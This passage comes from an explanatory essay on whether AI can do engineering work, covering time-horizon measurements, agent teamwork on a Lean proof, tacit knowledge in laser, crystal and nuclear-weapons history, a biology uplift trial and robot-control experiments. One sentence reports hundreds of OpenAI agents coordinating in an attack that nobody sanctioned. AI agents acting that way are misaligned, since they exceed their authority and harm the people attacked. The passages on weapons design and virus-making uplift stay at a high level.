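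The evaluation organization METR covers many more tasks with its 50 percent time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In spring 2026, METR estimated it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and in March 2026 it made a correction that lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent.

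A rising time horizon is evidence against the idea that models give up on any long task, but it doesn't measure persistence directly. The horizon is based on how long a person takes to do the task, and a model may need far less time. A model that fails half the time may also fail for reasons other than giving up.

### Teamwork among agents

The first attempts at the Fermat proof support Cantrill's doubt that AI is capable of teamwork. The agents had some early success, but they soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. Excluding boilerplate, only about 7 percent of the final proof comes from these attempts.

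The project succeeded after Anthropic's researchers moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and colleagues had built. DAPLab (2026), Peng's lab at Columbia University, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent chooses an open statement and proves it assuming certain simpler statements are true. Other agents can then work on those simpler statements at the same time, and once all of them are proved, the original statement is proved too. Each theorem also has a description in ordinary language, which lets agents search for results they can reuse.

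The platform gave the agents a shared memory. Engineering teams keep lists of open problems for the same reason, so needing one hardly counts against the agents. A claim that the agents were autonomous is harder to defend, because when the whole project was in trouble, it was the researchers who showed resilience by noticing that the collaboration was failing and changing how it worked.

Once they had the platform, the agents divided up the work and also checked each other's work. Before anyone tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, which caught several false ones early. On the last day, a reviewing agent approved a false lemma, and another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only argued about. That evening, about an hour and a half before the proof was complete, an agent objected to a different lemma. The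 agent that had approved it rechecked its own argument, found the mistake and decided to post a correction.

These agents were all Claude, so they probably shared most of their knowledge and many of their blind spots. They caught each other's mistakes because they had done different work. People on a human team also have different backgrounds. Cantrill says the breakthrough on Oxide's data corruption took somebody "a little bit less of an expert", and then a colleague recognized the suspicious address. Several copies of one model could check each other's calculations, but they might all overlook a pattern that only an outsider would find strange.

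In a smaller experiment, Anthropic researchers used agents on three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem, a result about writing large odd numbers as sums of three primes. The agents collaborated entirely through Prove2Me and finished in three days. Both projects are in mathematics, where an agent can state exactly what it needs from another and a computer can check the result. Engineers working on the interface between two chips often can't specify what they need that exactly or have a computer check what they get back. METR reported a case outside mathematics in August 2026, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated in an attack that nobody had sanctioned.

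So agents can do much of what Cantrill means by teamwork, at least where the work divides cleanly. But under the strict definition, even the Fermat run was not autonomous engineering, because people set priorities and rescued the project after its early failures. This evidence covers only the programs of 2026 and the arrangements around them, so it gives no reason to think that a program could never do those things too.

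### How Cantrill's view has moved

In 2023 Cantrill treated rigor as one of the human qualities that programs lack. In January 2026 he devoted an episode of the podcast Oxide and Friends, *Engineering Rigor in the LLM Age*, to the idea that LLMs can make engineering more rigorous.

He had just used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break up a lock in the kernel of Oxide's operating system. A lock makes parts of a program take turns, so breaking it up would let more work happen at once. He knew what the code should look like, chose a task that was likely to go well, and did not let the agent build the software. The agent read the comments in the source code to learn how unfamiliar parts worked. Its code had two subtle problems, which he says they resolved quickly, and the agent also made a subtle discovery. He estimates that the job took about two hours instead of four.

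His colleagues had gone further. Rain Paharia spent about three weeks writing the difficult part of a software library by hand. An LLM then extended the pattern to the rest, including thousands of lines of tests, in less than a day. Paharia had expected that work to take weeks. Crespo used Claude to investigate crashes in Ghostty, a program written in a language he had never used. Claude found three bugs, which the project confirmed and fixed. Crespo found this unsettling, because he had no relevant expertise and had given very little guidance.

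Torvalds kept an AI working when it would have stopped, but Paharia also described almost the reverse, in which an AI made it easier for a person to continue. A user had reported an obscure bug in a testing tool that Paharia maintains and suggested a fix. Paharia says that in the past the likely outcome would have been to accept the suggestion, which turned out to be badly incomplete. An LLM read the source code of several other programs to see how they handled the problem, and after two or three hours of trying and revising, Paharia had a proper fix of about 130 lines. If resilience means making the next attempt, either the person or the AI can supply it.

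Cantrill ended the episode by saying that people will use LLMs as tools and "they're not coming to replace you". His co-host Leventhal said that vibe coding, in which people accept generated programs without looking inside, by definition involves a lack of curiosity, and Cantrill agreed. In both remarks, curiosity and responsibility stay with the person. This is compatible with the 2023 talk, which put more emphasis on what programs lack and less on what engineers can do with them.

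In a later interview, o11ycast's *Ep. #89, Software Is the Killer App for AI with Bryan Cantrill*, he calls the tools remarkable and says everybody at Oxide should use them, if only to learn where they work and where they don't. Neither conversation returns to willpower or drive. He still dismisses fears of extinction as "religion", and he repeats his daughter's remark, which he had also used in the 2023 talk, that AI has no arms or legs. He calls this extremely important, but it is a different objection from the one about character, because making a program more persistent would not answer it.

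## Knowledge that is not written down

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not written down, or cannot write down. For example, somebody at Chelsio presumably knew why the company's network chip needed a 500-ohm strap resistor, but the reference design Oxide's engineers had did not give the reason. The middle version of the claim depends heavily on tacit knowledge. If much of engineering is tacit, a program could read every published manual and paper and still not know how to make something work.

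The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who emigrated to Britain and later turned to philosophy. He summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal Studies in Intelligence, Dennis explains that Polanyi also had a political motive. He feared that governments were destroying the freedom of science, and he opposed British admirers of central planning. If the knowledge that matters in research is personal, no government can possess it, and scientists should run science themselves. This gave Polanyi a reason to prefer the strong claim that such knowledge cannot be told over the weaker claim that nobody has told it yet, and the difference between the two is the main issue for AI.

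Polanyi's best-known example is riding a bicycle. A rider who begins to tip over steers into the fall, and the slower the bicycle is going, the tighter the curve has to be. For a steady turn, the physics is

radius of the curve = speed² ÷ (g × tangent of the lean angle)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 meters per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 meters. At half the speed it is about 7. Cyclists follow this rule without having heard of it, and reading it has never kept a beginner upright.

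### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, has studied since the early 1970s how scientists pass on what they know. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) defines tacit knowledge as what scientists can pass on through personal contact but have not put, or cannot put, into formulas, diagrams or words. His 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* divides it into relational, somatic and collective knowledge.

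Relational knowledge is knowledge that somebody could tell but doesn't. It may be a secret, or a journal may not have room for it. Often the person who has it doesn't realize that the other person needs it. Collins calls this mismatched salience. Two experimenters pay attention to different details, so one doesn't think to mention something and the other doesn't think to ask about it. In principle, a machine can acquire relational knowledge from somebody who has it, or by taking the relevant measurement itself.

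Somatic knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. People can't convey it in words because human bodies don't acquire such skills from descriptions. A machine with a tilt sensor can calculate the steering angle many times a second, so it may be able to use a written rule for balancing that is useless to a person. Engineers have built robots that ride bicycles, so machines can have somatic skills in principle, though a factory job demands much more than balance.

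Collective knowledge belongs to a community and changes as the community does. Collins distinguishes balancing a bicycle from riding it in traffic, where the cyclist must know how drivers in that city behave and what they expect. Engineers have collective knowledge about what counts as a clean solder joint and how much testing is enough for a given customer. People pick it up by taking part in the community. Collins thinks that nobody knows how to build a machine that could do the same, and that collective knowledge is the only one of his three kinds that machines may never be able to acquire.

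Language models are a hard case for that view. In 2001 Collins used speaking one's native language as his example of an ability that people can pass on only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Language models now write acceptable sentences in dozens of languages. They learned by imitating text and took part in no conversations until training was well advanced. In his 2024 article *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins describes a much narrower gap between machines and people than he did in 2001. He accepts that the improvement in handling language is startling but argues that learning from the internet is not the same as growing up in a society. He thinks this is why models produce fabrications as fluently as facts, and he leaves open whether later models could acquire something equivalent to an upbringing.

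### Copying a laser

In his first case study, *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how laboratories learned to build the transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser, which uses carbon dioxide at ordinary atmospheric pressure. The laser suited his purpose because it was obvious whether one worked, as the infrared beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. A Canadian defense laboratory first ran one in 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it in early 1970. The parts were cheap, and someone who had already built the simpler version of the laser could build another in a few days.

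In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and he later interviewed people at five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried and much had been published by then. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked there. Even a visit often wasn't enough. One British group built what they believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not make it run, and gave up. Two people told Collins they had tried and failed to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one.

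In *Q&A* (2021), a Physics Today interview, Collins explains one hidden cause of failure. The laser has a large, heavy capacitor, which stores electric charge and releases it through the gas. People who had seen a working laser built a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the top electrode. People who had only a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the electrode too long for the laser to work.

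The length matters because the discharge has to be fast. At atmospheric pressure, a current through gas tends to collapse into an arc, a single bright spark, but the laser needs a discharge spread evenly through the gas. The builders therefore used a pulse too short for an arc to form. But every wire has some inductance. A current creates a magnetic field around the wire, and building up that field takes energy, so the current can only rise gradually. With a voltage V across an inductance L, the current grows at a rate of V ÷ L. A longer wire has a larger L, so the current rises more slowly for the same voltage.

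A rough calculation shows how the time depends on the wire. If the current starts at zero and grows at V ÷ L, the charge that has flowed after a time t is ½ × (V ÷ L) × t². The capacitor, with capacitance C, starts with a charge of C × V. It is empty when the two are equal:

½ × (V ÷ L) × t² = C × V, so t = √(2LC)

The voltage cancels out, so a more powerful supply would not have helped. The full calculation allows for the capacitor's voltage falling as it empties. If we ignore resistance, it gives (π ÷ 2) × √(LC), which is only slightly longer. The square root appears because the charge that has flowed grows with the square of the time. Quadrupling either the inductance or the capacitance therefore doubles the time.

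A straight wire has an inductance of very roughly one microhenry per meter. Suppose the capacitor is 20 nanofarads and the wire is the only source of inductance (these are not Collins's figures). The capacitor then empties in about 70 nanoseconds with 10 centimeters of wire and about 220 with a meter. If an arc needs 150 nanoseconds to form, the laser works with the shorter wire but makes sparks with the longer one.

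A circuit diagram shows the wire as a line whose length has no meaning. All of these physicists knew what inductance was, but they did not know that it mattered at this point in this device, which is relational knowledge in Collins's later terms. A good enough reasoner might have suspected the wire, as it might have suspected Chelsio's resistor, but it would have had many other possible causes to consider.

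Even people with working lasers didn't always know which details mattered. Collins describes a laboratory that gave others equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One recipient could not overcome the difficulties. But another British laboratory filed the electrodes by hand from rough templates, an American one used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked well.

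Competing laboratories deliberately left some information out of their articles. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done it, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". So the failures to build a laser from published articles were partly due to these omissions, and they don't show that the information couldn't be put into words. Collins also mentions a later article with scale drawings, photographs and part numbers. An American university laboratory set out to build a laser from it, but began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances.

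Collins doesn't claim that building a TEA laser from publications was impossible. He notes that a laboratory might reinvent it, and that one British and one French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version. He chose a new experimental field because tacit knowledge would be easy to see there, so his study can't show how common the problem is in established fields.

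### Sapphire and grease

The sapphire case took much longer. For about 20 years a group at Moscow State University, led by Vladimir Braginsky, had reported extraordinarily high quality factors for sapphire crystals. The quality factor, or Q, describes how slowly a vibrating object loses energy. A bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. The amplitude of the vibration falls to about 37 percent of its starting value in a time of

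Q ÷ (π × frequency)

Researchers in Moscow reported Qs of up to 400 million. The small crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so by this formula the amplitude would take about 53 minutes to fall that far. Nobody in the West had measured a Q above about 50 million, which corresponds to less than seven minutes. Physicists wanted very high-Q mirrors for detecting gravitational waves, so several universities tried to match the result.

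To measure Q, the experimenters hang the crystal in a loop of thread or wire inside a vacuum chamber, set it vibrating, and use a laser to watch the vibration die away. The crystal loses energy to the thread, the clamp and the remaining air, so a poor setup gives a low reading. Collins notes that a falsely high reading is hard to get by accident. This made Moscow's high readings more credible, but some Western scientists still doubted them.

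Members of a Glasgow University group spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow team tried 20 different suspensions over three weeks without getting a Q above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and replied that this crystal was not as good as he had said. The Glasgow physicists believed him because they had watched him work, though the same reply from a stranger would have sounded like an excuse. He came back in the summer of 1999, and after a week of long days they measured a Q of more than 100 million, the first in the West. A member of the team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

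Checkhov did many things differently from the Glasgow team. He hung the crystal on very fine Chinese silk thread instead of steel piano wire, and he made the suspension much shorter. He also halved the time spent pumping out the chamber, because a moderate vacuum was good enough for trial runs. The Glasgow physicists said they mostly learned patience from him. They had been inclined to accept a figure after getting it several times in a morning, whereas Checkhov would go on making tiny changes for days.

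A thin film of fat between the thread and the crystal reduces friction. Braginsky and two colleagues had written in a book that this film was important, and had even suggested pork fat, but the book did not say how much to use, which is hard to put into words. Too much made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. Checkhov had two methods. He either hung the crystal first in a thicker thread that had been greased with lard and wiped, which left a faint ring of fat for the fine thread to sit in, or ran the fine thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow team adopted the ear method and found that only some people had suitable skin. They recorded in their notebooks the use of "Fred-greased Russian thread" and a switch back from George's grease to Fred's.

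Collins attributes some, but not all, of the 20-year delay to missing tacit knowledge. The Cold War had also kept the groups apart, and the Russians had let people think that their crystals might be special ones developed for the military. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported an independent replication using tungsten wire, so it was possible to replicate the result without a visit from Moscow.

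In the same paper, a physicist remarks that nobody would believe a helium–neon laser could work unless they already knew it did, because getting one started takes so much patience. Knowing that the laser can work is the same advantage the Fermat agents had in knowing that a proof existed. Collins proposes that scientists publish how many attempts a result took, and how many it still takes, so that others know how long to keep trying. A program could use those numbers as easily as a person could.

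### Could the world forget how to make nuclear weapons?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), sociologists who had interviewed American weapons designers, applied the idea of tacit knowledge to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argued that if countries stopped designing the weapons, and the designers died without training successors, the weapons would be uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense". Anyone who wanted them again would have to do something more like inventing than copying.

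Mackenzie and Spinardi's evidence is historical. Their newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, recalls that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs, because the work would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand people. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design. Even with Stalin's full support, Soviet physicists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain's attempt to copy the design also took longer. In the 1990s designers still insisted that their computer simulations did not replace human judgment, and the United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers.

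Those delays had other causes besides missing know-how. The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country that the war had devastated. Britain fits the argument poorly, because several British scientists had worked on the American bomb. If people carry tacit knowledge with them, Britain should have had a good deal of it, yet its program was still slow.

Dennis adds the case of the second American weapons laboratory, which opened at Livermore, California, in 1952. Neither espionage nor distance was a factor. Livermore's designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written, but their first two tests failed, partly from inexperience and partly because they were deliberately trying unfamiliar designs. Dennis calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower", concluding that it is unlikely to stop a weapons program but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take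 longer.

National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government documents, describes a relevant experiment that Livermore itself had run, the Nth Country Experiment of 1964 to 1967. The laboratory asked young physicists with no weapons background to produce a credible bomb design using only public sources. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work. Robert Selden joined in 1965 and continued with Dobson after Pipkorn left. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that facial expressions would not give anything away. After about three years they submitted a design. A Livermore weapons designer eventually told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

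This is strong evidence that a basic design doesn't require personal contact with earlier designers. But nobody built the device, so the experiment didn't test the skills of the machinists and chemists needed to make it. The design also assumed that a large production complex already existed. The participants were in the top quarter of new American physics PhDs. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), they could also describe a test and have real bomb designers calculate the result. This gave them feedback that a country working alone would have needed experiments to get.

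Dobson said their big advantage over the original designers was knowing that a bomb could work. That knowledge will survive any amount of disarmament. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede in their newspaper article that people prepared to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. Selden, who went on to work at both Livermore and Los Alamos, said much the same decades later about a skilled group with a lot of resources. So uninvention is most plausible for advanced weapons that depend on a small group of experienced designers. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a whole system of materials, skills and institutions.

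### How AI might acquire tacit knowledge

The laboratories in these stories acquired tacit knowledge by meeting people who had it or rediscovering it themselves. An AI system can attempt both, and it can also learn from records that few people would have the patience to read.

Published papers are a poor guide to practice, but people leave many other traces, such as bug reports, forum posts, mailing lists, laboratory notebooks and videos. The skin grease was mentioned in the Glasgow notebooks well before it appeared in any journal. A model trained on enough examples also learns conventions that nobody has managed to state as rules. In 1974 Collins gave the example of the letter x in algebra, which means the same thing throughout one equation and may mean something else in the next. He argued that no list of past uses could tell anyone how to use it in future. Language models use x correctly,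 although no programmer gave them the rules.

They can learn only what somebody recorded this way. The Glasgow notebooks were private. The height of a capacitor above a bench would probably not appear in a notebook, although it might be visible in a photograph.

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (August 2026) is about turning records of practice into advice, and its second study was an online experiment with novice tutors. The tutors received written guidelines, some of which a language model had produced by putting tacit knowledge into words. Each tutor then replied to five conversations that ended with a student's mistake, and the researchers judged how useful and how caring the replies were. Tutoring by text is a favorable case for turning records into advice, because the transcript contains nearly everything the tutor did. A transcript of two physicists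 talking beside a laser would leave out most of what mattered.

An AI can also ask people for what isn't written down. Experts don't mention what they don't know is important, a problem called mismatched salience. But a model that knows a lot of physics can put together a long list of questions, including ones a person might be embarrassed to ask, such as how long each wire is. Some relational knowledge takes only one message to get. Renesas, for instance, had already fixed the regulator bug that held up Oxide. Competitors may hold information back, though. One of Collins's scientists said that he had always told visitors the truth, "but not the whole truth", and he might not tell a program more.

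Rediscovery through trial needs no cooperation, but it takes equipment and time. Somebody discovered by trial that the banister rail worked. An automated laboratory could try many more threads and greases than the Glasgow researchers did, and would be less likely to stop at the same disappointing figure after one morning, provided that its developers had designed it to keep going. Each run would still require pumping out the chamber and waiting about 20 minutes for a good crystal's vibration to decay enough to measure.

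The problem often disappears because somebody builds the skill into a product. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. In its early days, each laboratory had one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Now laboratories buy a machine and learn to operate it. An AI system, like a new student, needs to acquire only the tacit knowledge that no supplier has yet built into a product, though there is always some in a field that changes quickly.

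### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large randomized trial of whether chatbots help people overcome this barrier. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, on five tasks that together represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 could use the internet but not language models. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Nobody taught the participants laboratory technique or told them which materials to use, and the assessors didn't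 know who had used a model.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, the study's main measure, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without. That difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

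With only nine successes overall, the trial could not have shown a moderate effect on the main outcome. Even if language models had doubled the success rate, from about five people to about ten, a trial of this size would have missed the effect more often than not. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a reduction of about a quarter and more than a doubling. The people with language models also got further through the procedures. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people with language models than without completed the step.

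Some of the limits were in the models' explicit knowledge. On one task they often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which manual skill could not have corrected. But both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. This is consistent with Collins's account, since a video shows how somebody holds and moves things, and he counts what people teach by pointing and demonstrating as a kind of knowledge that words don't convey. Participants with models became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping them, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

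The trial used models from mid-2025, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. METR's time horizon has risen a great deal since then, but it measures work on computers, and there is no reason to expect help at a laboratory bench to have improved at the same rate. The trial also compared one kind of remote help with another. No participant had an experienced colleague at the next bench, so we can't infer from it how much of what Checkhov brought to Glasgow a chatbot could replace.

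## Skilled hands and the control of physical machines

The novices in the biology trial had instructions but lacked manual skill. American aircraft makers in the 1930s, by contrast, had skilled riveters, but nobody yet knew how to make the new kind of joint that faster airplanes needed.

### Flush riveting

A rivet is a metal pin with a head at one end. Riveters often work in pairs. One puts the rivet through holes in two overlapping sheets and hammers the head with a powered gun. The other holds a heavy bar against the far end, which spreads into a second head and clamps the sheets together. A rounded head sticks out and slows the airplane. According to American Heritage, the Hall PH-1 flying boat may have been the first airplane whose rivet heads did not stick out.

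A flush rivet has a cone-shaped head that sits in a matching recess. Workers form the recess in thin sheets by dimpling, or pressing the metal into a cone, and in thicker sheets by countersinking, or cutting the cone out. Kitplanes' *Dimpling for Beauty and Speed* puts the thickness limit for dimpling aluminum at about 0.032 inches (0.8 millimeters).

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, described the history of the flush-riveted joint in his 1990 book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*. *Invention of Flush Riveting*, an amateur airplane builder's summary of Vincenti's chapter on the joint, mentions that early rivet heads had angles from 78 to 130 degrees before 100 became standard. Manufacturers also had to invent tools for making the recesses. Berlin's *Flush Riveting Considerations for Quantity Production* (1939) covered only the search for the right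 tools, not aerodynamics or strength.

A riveter who starts with the rivet head level with the sheet, as it appears in a drawing of the finished joint, is likely to make a poor joint. In *A Study of the Tightness and Flushness of Machine-Countersunk Rivets for Aircraft*, Lundquist and Gottlieb (1942) measured how far the head stood above or below the sheet before hammering. Heads that started below the surface ended up nearly flush but loose, and the sheets began to shift permanently under loads close to zero. Heads that started above the surface were tight but still stuck out afterwards. Starting exactly level could in principle make the rivet both tight and flush, but it required very small tolerances in the head and the hole, and even then the hammering left a slight ring-shaped dip.

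Lundquist and Gottlieb's practical answer was for the riveter to leave the head too high on purpose, by 0.020 inches (half a millimeter) in one set of tests, and then mill off the excess. They got even tighter joints by inserting an ordinary round-headed rivet from the other side, so that hammering formed the outer head inside the recess.

Anyone can now read that advice, including a language model. According to Vincenti, the riveters still relied on a "feel" for how much pressure to apply. Too little leaves the rivet loose, and too much damages the skin. The right amount varies a little from hole to hole, and the riveter has to judge it while the gun is running.

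In Kitplanes' *The Master's Kiss*, a builder describes a trick he learned from a master of metal airplanes. Before inserting the rivet, he gives the dimple a one-and-a-half-turn twist with a countersinking bit, which shaves off a very fine layer and makes the fit perfect. It is easy to write down the number of turns but difficult to describe how hard to press.

Machines can take over much of this work when engineers control the conditions closely. Zieve, Fenty and Çelek (2014), in *Riveting Thin A320 Stacks*, describe a machine that rivets fuselage panels for Airbus. Its normal process deformed the panel where both layers of metal were thinner than 2 millimeters. The engineers solved this by keeping the part that presses on the panel extended while the machine formed the rivet. A machine like this can repeat the work without a riveter's feel, but people had to work out the new method when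 the panels changed.

### Skill without rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that expert skill in general goes beyond what written rules can capture. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued that people start with rules and later stop relying on them. A learner driver changes gear at a set speed, and a slightly better driver also listens to the engine. An expert just changes gear and usually can't say what prompted it. When pressed for rules, the expert gives the ones taught to beginners. The brothers concluded that a program built from such rules might become competent but never expert.

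They supported this with a small experiment on Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. He played at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers read to him at about one per second, and still more than held his own. The arithmetic should have ruined his game if he had been reasoning his way to each move.

One objection is that Kaplan's brain may have been following rules he was not aware of. But the argument's main limit today is that the Dreyfuses were criticizing programs with hand-written rules, while neural networks learn from examples without anyone having to state a rule. The brothers acknowledged this difference in a 1988 essay. They argued that to generalize as people do, a network would probably need something like a human body and human needs, but this claim is much less certain than the one about rules.

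Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests but lacked a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed the gap to evolution, which has refined perception and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is recent and perhaps not very difficult once somebody finds the right method. He expected the gap to close and robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years.

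Robot developers now use the approach that the Dreyfuses' first argument did not rule out. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, explains that robots in ordinary surroundings meet an unlimited variety of objects and tasks, so engineering each skill separately is impractical. Developers instead train one large model on many recorded robot movements and reuse it for different tasks. The most common kind, a vision-language-action model, takes camera images and an instruction as input and produces a movement.

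### Closed-loop control

In August 2025, a team of Anthropic staff told a four-legged robot to walk forward at one meter per second for five seconds. The command was open-loop, meaning that the controller didn't check what happened after sending it. The team had overlooked a table less than five meters away, where another team was sitting. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the organizer grabbed the robot and switched it off in time.

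A closed-loop controller repeats four steps:

1. Measure where the robot is.
2. Subtract this from where it should be, which gives the error.
3. Command a movement that removes some fraction of the error.
4. Let the robot move, and measure again.

If the fraction is k, then after each cycle

new error = old error − k × measured error

The loop doesn't need a perfect model of the floor or the motors, because any error in a command's result shows up in the next measurement. But the measurement must be recent. Suppose a robot has been 20 centimeters to the right of its path for at least one cycle. The table shows its offset afterwards, where negative numbers mean it is too far to the left.

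| Cycle | Current measurement, full correction | Measurement one cycle old, full correction | Measurement one cycle old, quarter correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 cm | 20 cm | 20 cm |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 2 | 0 | −20 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | −20 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 20 | 1 |

With the old measurement and full correction, the robot reaches the path in the first cycle. It then corrects an error it no longer has and keeps swinging from side to side forever. If the measurement is two cycles old, any correction above about 62 percent makes the swings grow. Smaller corrections keep the robot stable but return it to the path slowly.

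Poor sensing causes different problems. If a camera always reports the robot as 5 centimeters to the left of its true position, the control loop will bring the *measured* error to zero and leave the robot 5 centimeters too far to the right. If the camera's errors are random, the robot reacts to position errors that don't exist. Gentler corrections average some of this out, but they again make the robot slower.

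A robot pushing a beach ball needs a fast feedback loop, because a push slightly off center sends the ball sideways, and it keeps rolling until the robot catches up. Riveters and people picking up a wet glass use similar feedback from their fingertips, and they correct their grip before they consciously notice a slip.

A language model often takes several seconds to choose its next action, which is too slow for steering a rolling ball. It can instead write a program that runs the control loop many times a second. The model then has to anticipate what corrections the program will need, or test the program on the robot and revise it.

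### Project Fetch

The runaway robot was part of the first phase of Project Fetch, which measured how much Claude helped people who were not robotics experts. Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers and engineers into two teams of four. Both teams had the internet, but only one could use Claude. In one day, each team had to drive a robot dog with the maker's controller, connect to its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with light), write its own program to steer the robot, and finally program it to find a beach ball and bring it back by itself.

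The team with Claude finished seven of eight tasks, and the team without Claude finished six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half the time. The teams differed most in how quickly they connected to the robot. The internet offered many methods and some false information, and the team without Claude gave up on the easiest method too early. The organizers eventually gave them a hint. The team without Claude was faster at a few other tasks, including writing the steering program, but the program from the team with Claude was easier to use because it showed live video.

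Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball on its own. The team with Claude came close. Its robot could find the ball, walk to it and push it around. The team had trained it to recognize a green ball, which at first caused trouble when the ball lay on green artificial grass.

In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone. It took 9 minutes and 35 seconds on average to complete the four tasks that both human teams had finished, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. The model wrote 1,045 lines of code, about a tenth as much as the team with Claude, and much of it worked the first time. Less than a year earlier, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot.

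Opus 4.7 also failed to bring the ball home. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock the ball in the right direction, but with poor control. The model did in minutes what had taken educated adults hours, yet failed at something a small child can do with a foot, which is close to what Moravec would have predicted.

After some practice with the maker's controller, the volunteers could nudge the ball back to the start, but none of them managed to write a program that did it. They had a skill that they couldn't turn into instructions within a day, as the Dreyfuses would expect. A researcher with more experience of robots did program the robot to fetch, so the skill can be put into code.

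This comparison has several weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own model, and it ran only three trials. A person plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, and approved the model's commands and each move to the next task. The human teams were beginners, and Ilie and colleagues do not say how long the experienced researcher took. The robot could already walk and balance, so the experiment did not test the lowest and fastest level of control. Ilie and colleagues think it "very likely" that current versions of Claude could program the fetching with more time and better supporting software, but they did not show this.

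### Robot hands in 2026

Hands are harder to control than legs on a flat floor, because they have more joints and the object they handle moves too. Three papers from the second half of 2026, or just before it, describe trials on real robots. *Dexterous Point Policy* (2026) describes a robot hand trained on demonstrations by people. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a general model that its developers tried on several robots. *DexLatentWorld* (2026) describes a robot with a five-fingered hand that was not in its training data. The robot's software predicted how the scene would look after various possible movements, chose the movement whose predicted result was closest to a picture of the goal, carried it out and then planned again.

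| Source | What the robot did | Success |
|---|---|---|
| *Dexterous Point Policy* | Picked up and placed familiar objects | 81.7% |
| *Dexterous Point Policy* | Did the same with new objects | 76.7% |
| *Dexterous Point Policy* | Manipulated objects and used tools | 63.9% |
| *DexLatentWorld* | Pushed boxes, and grasped a cup, a bottle and a scarf | 43 of 50 tries |
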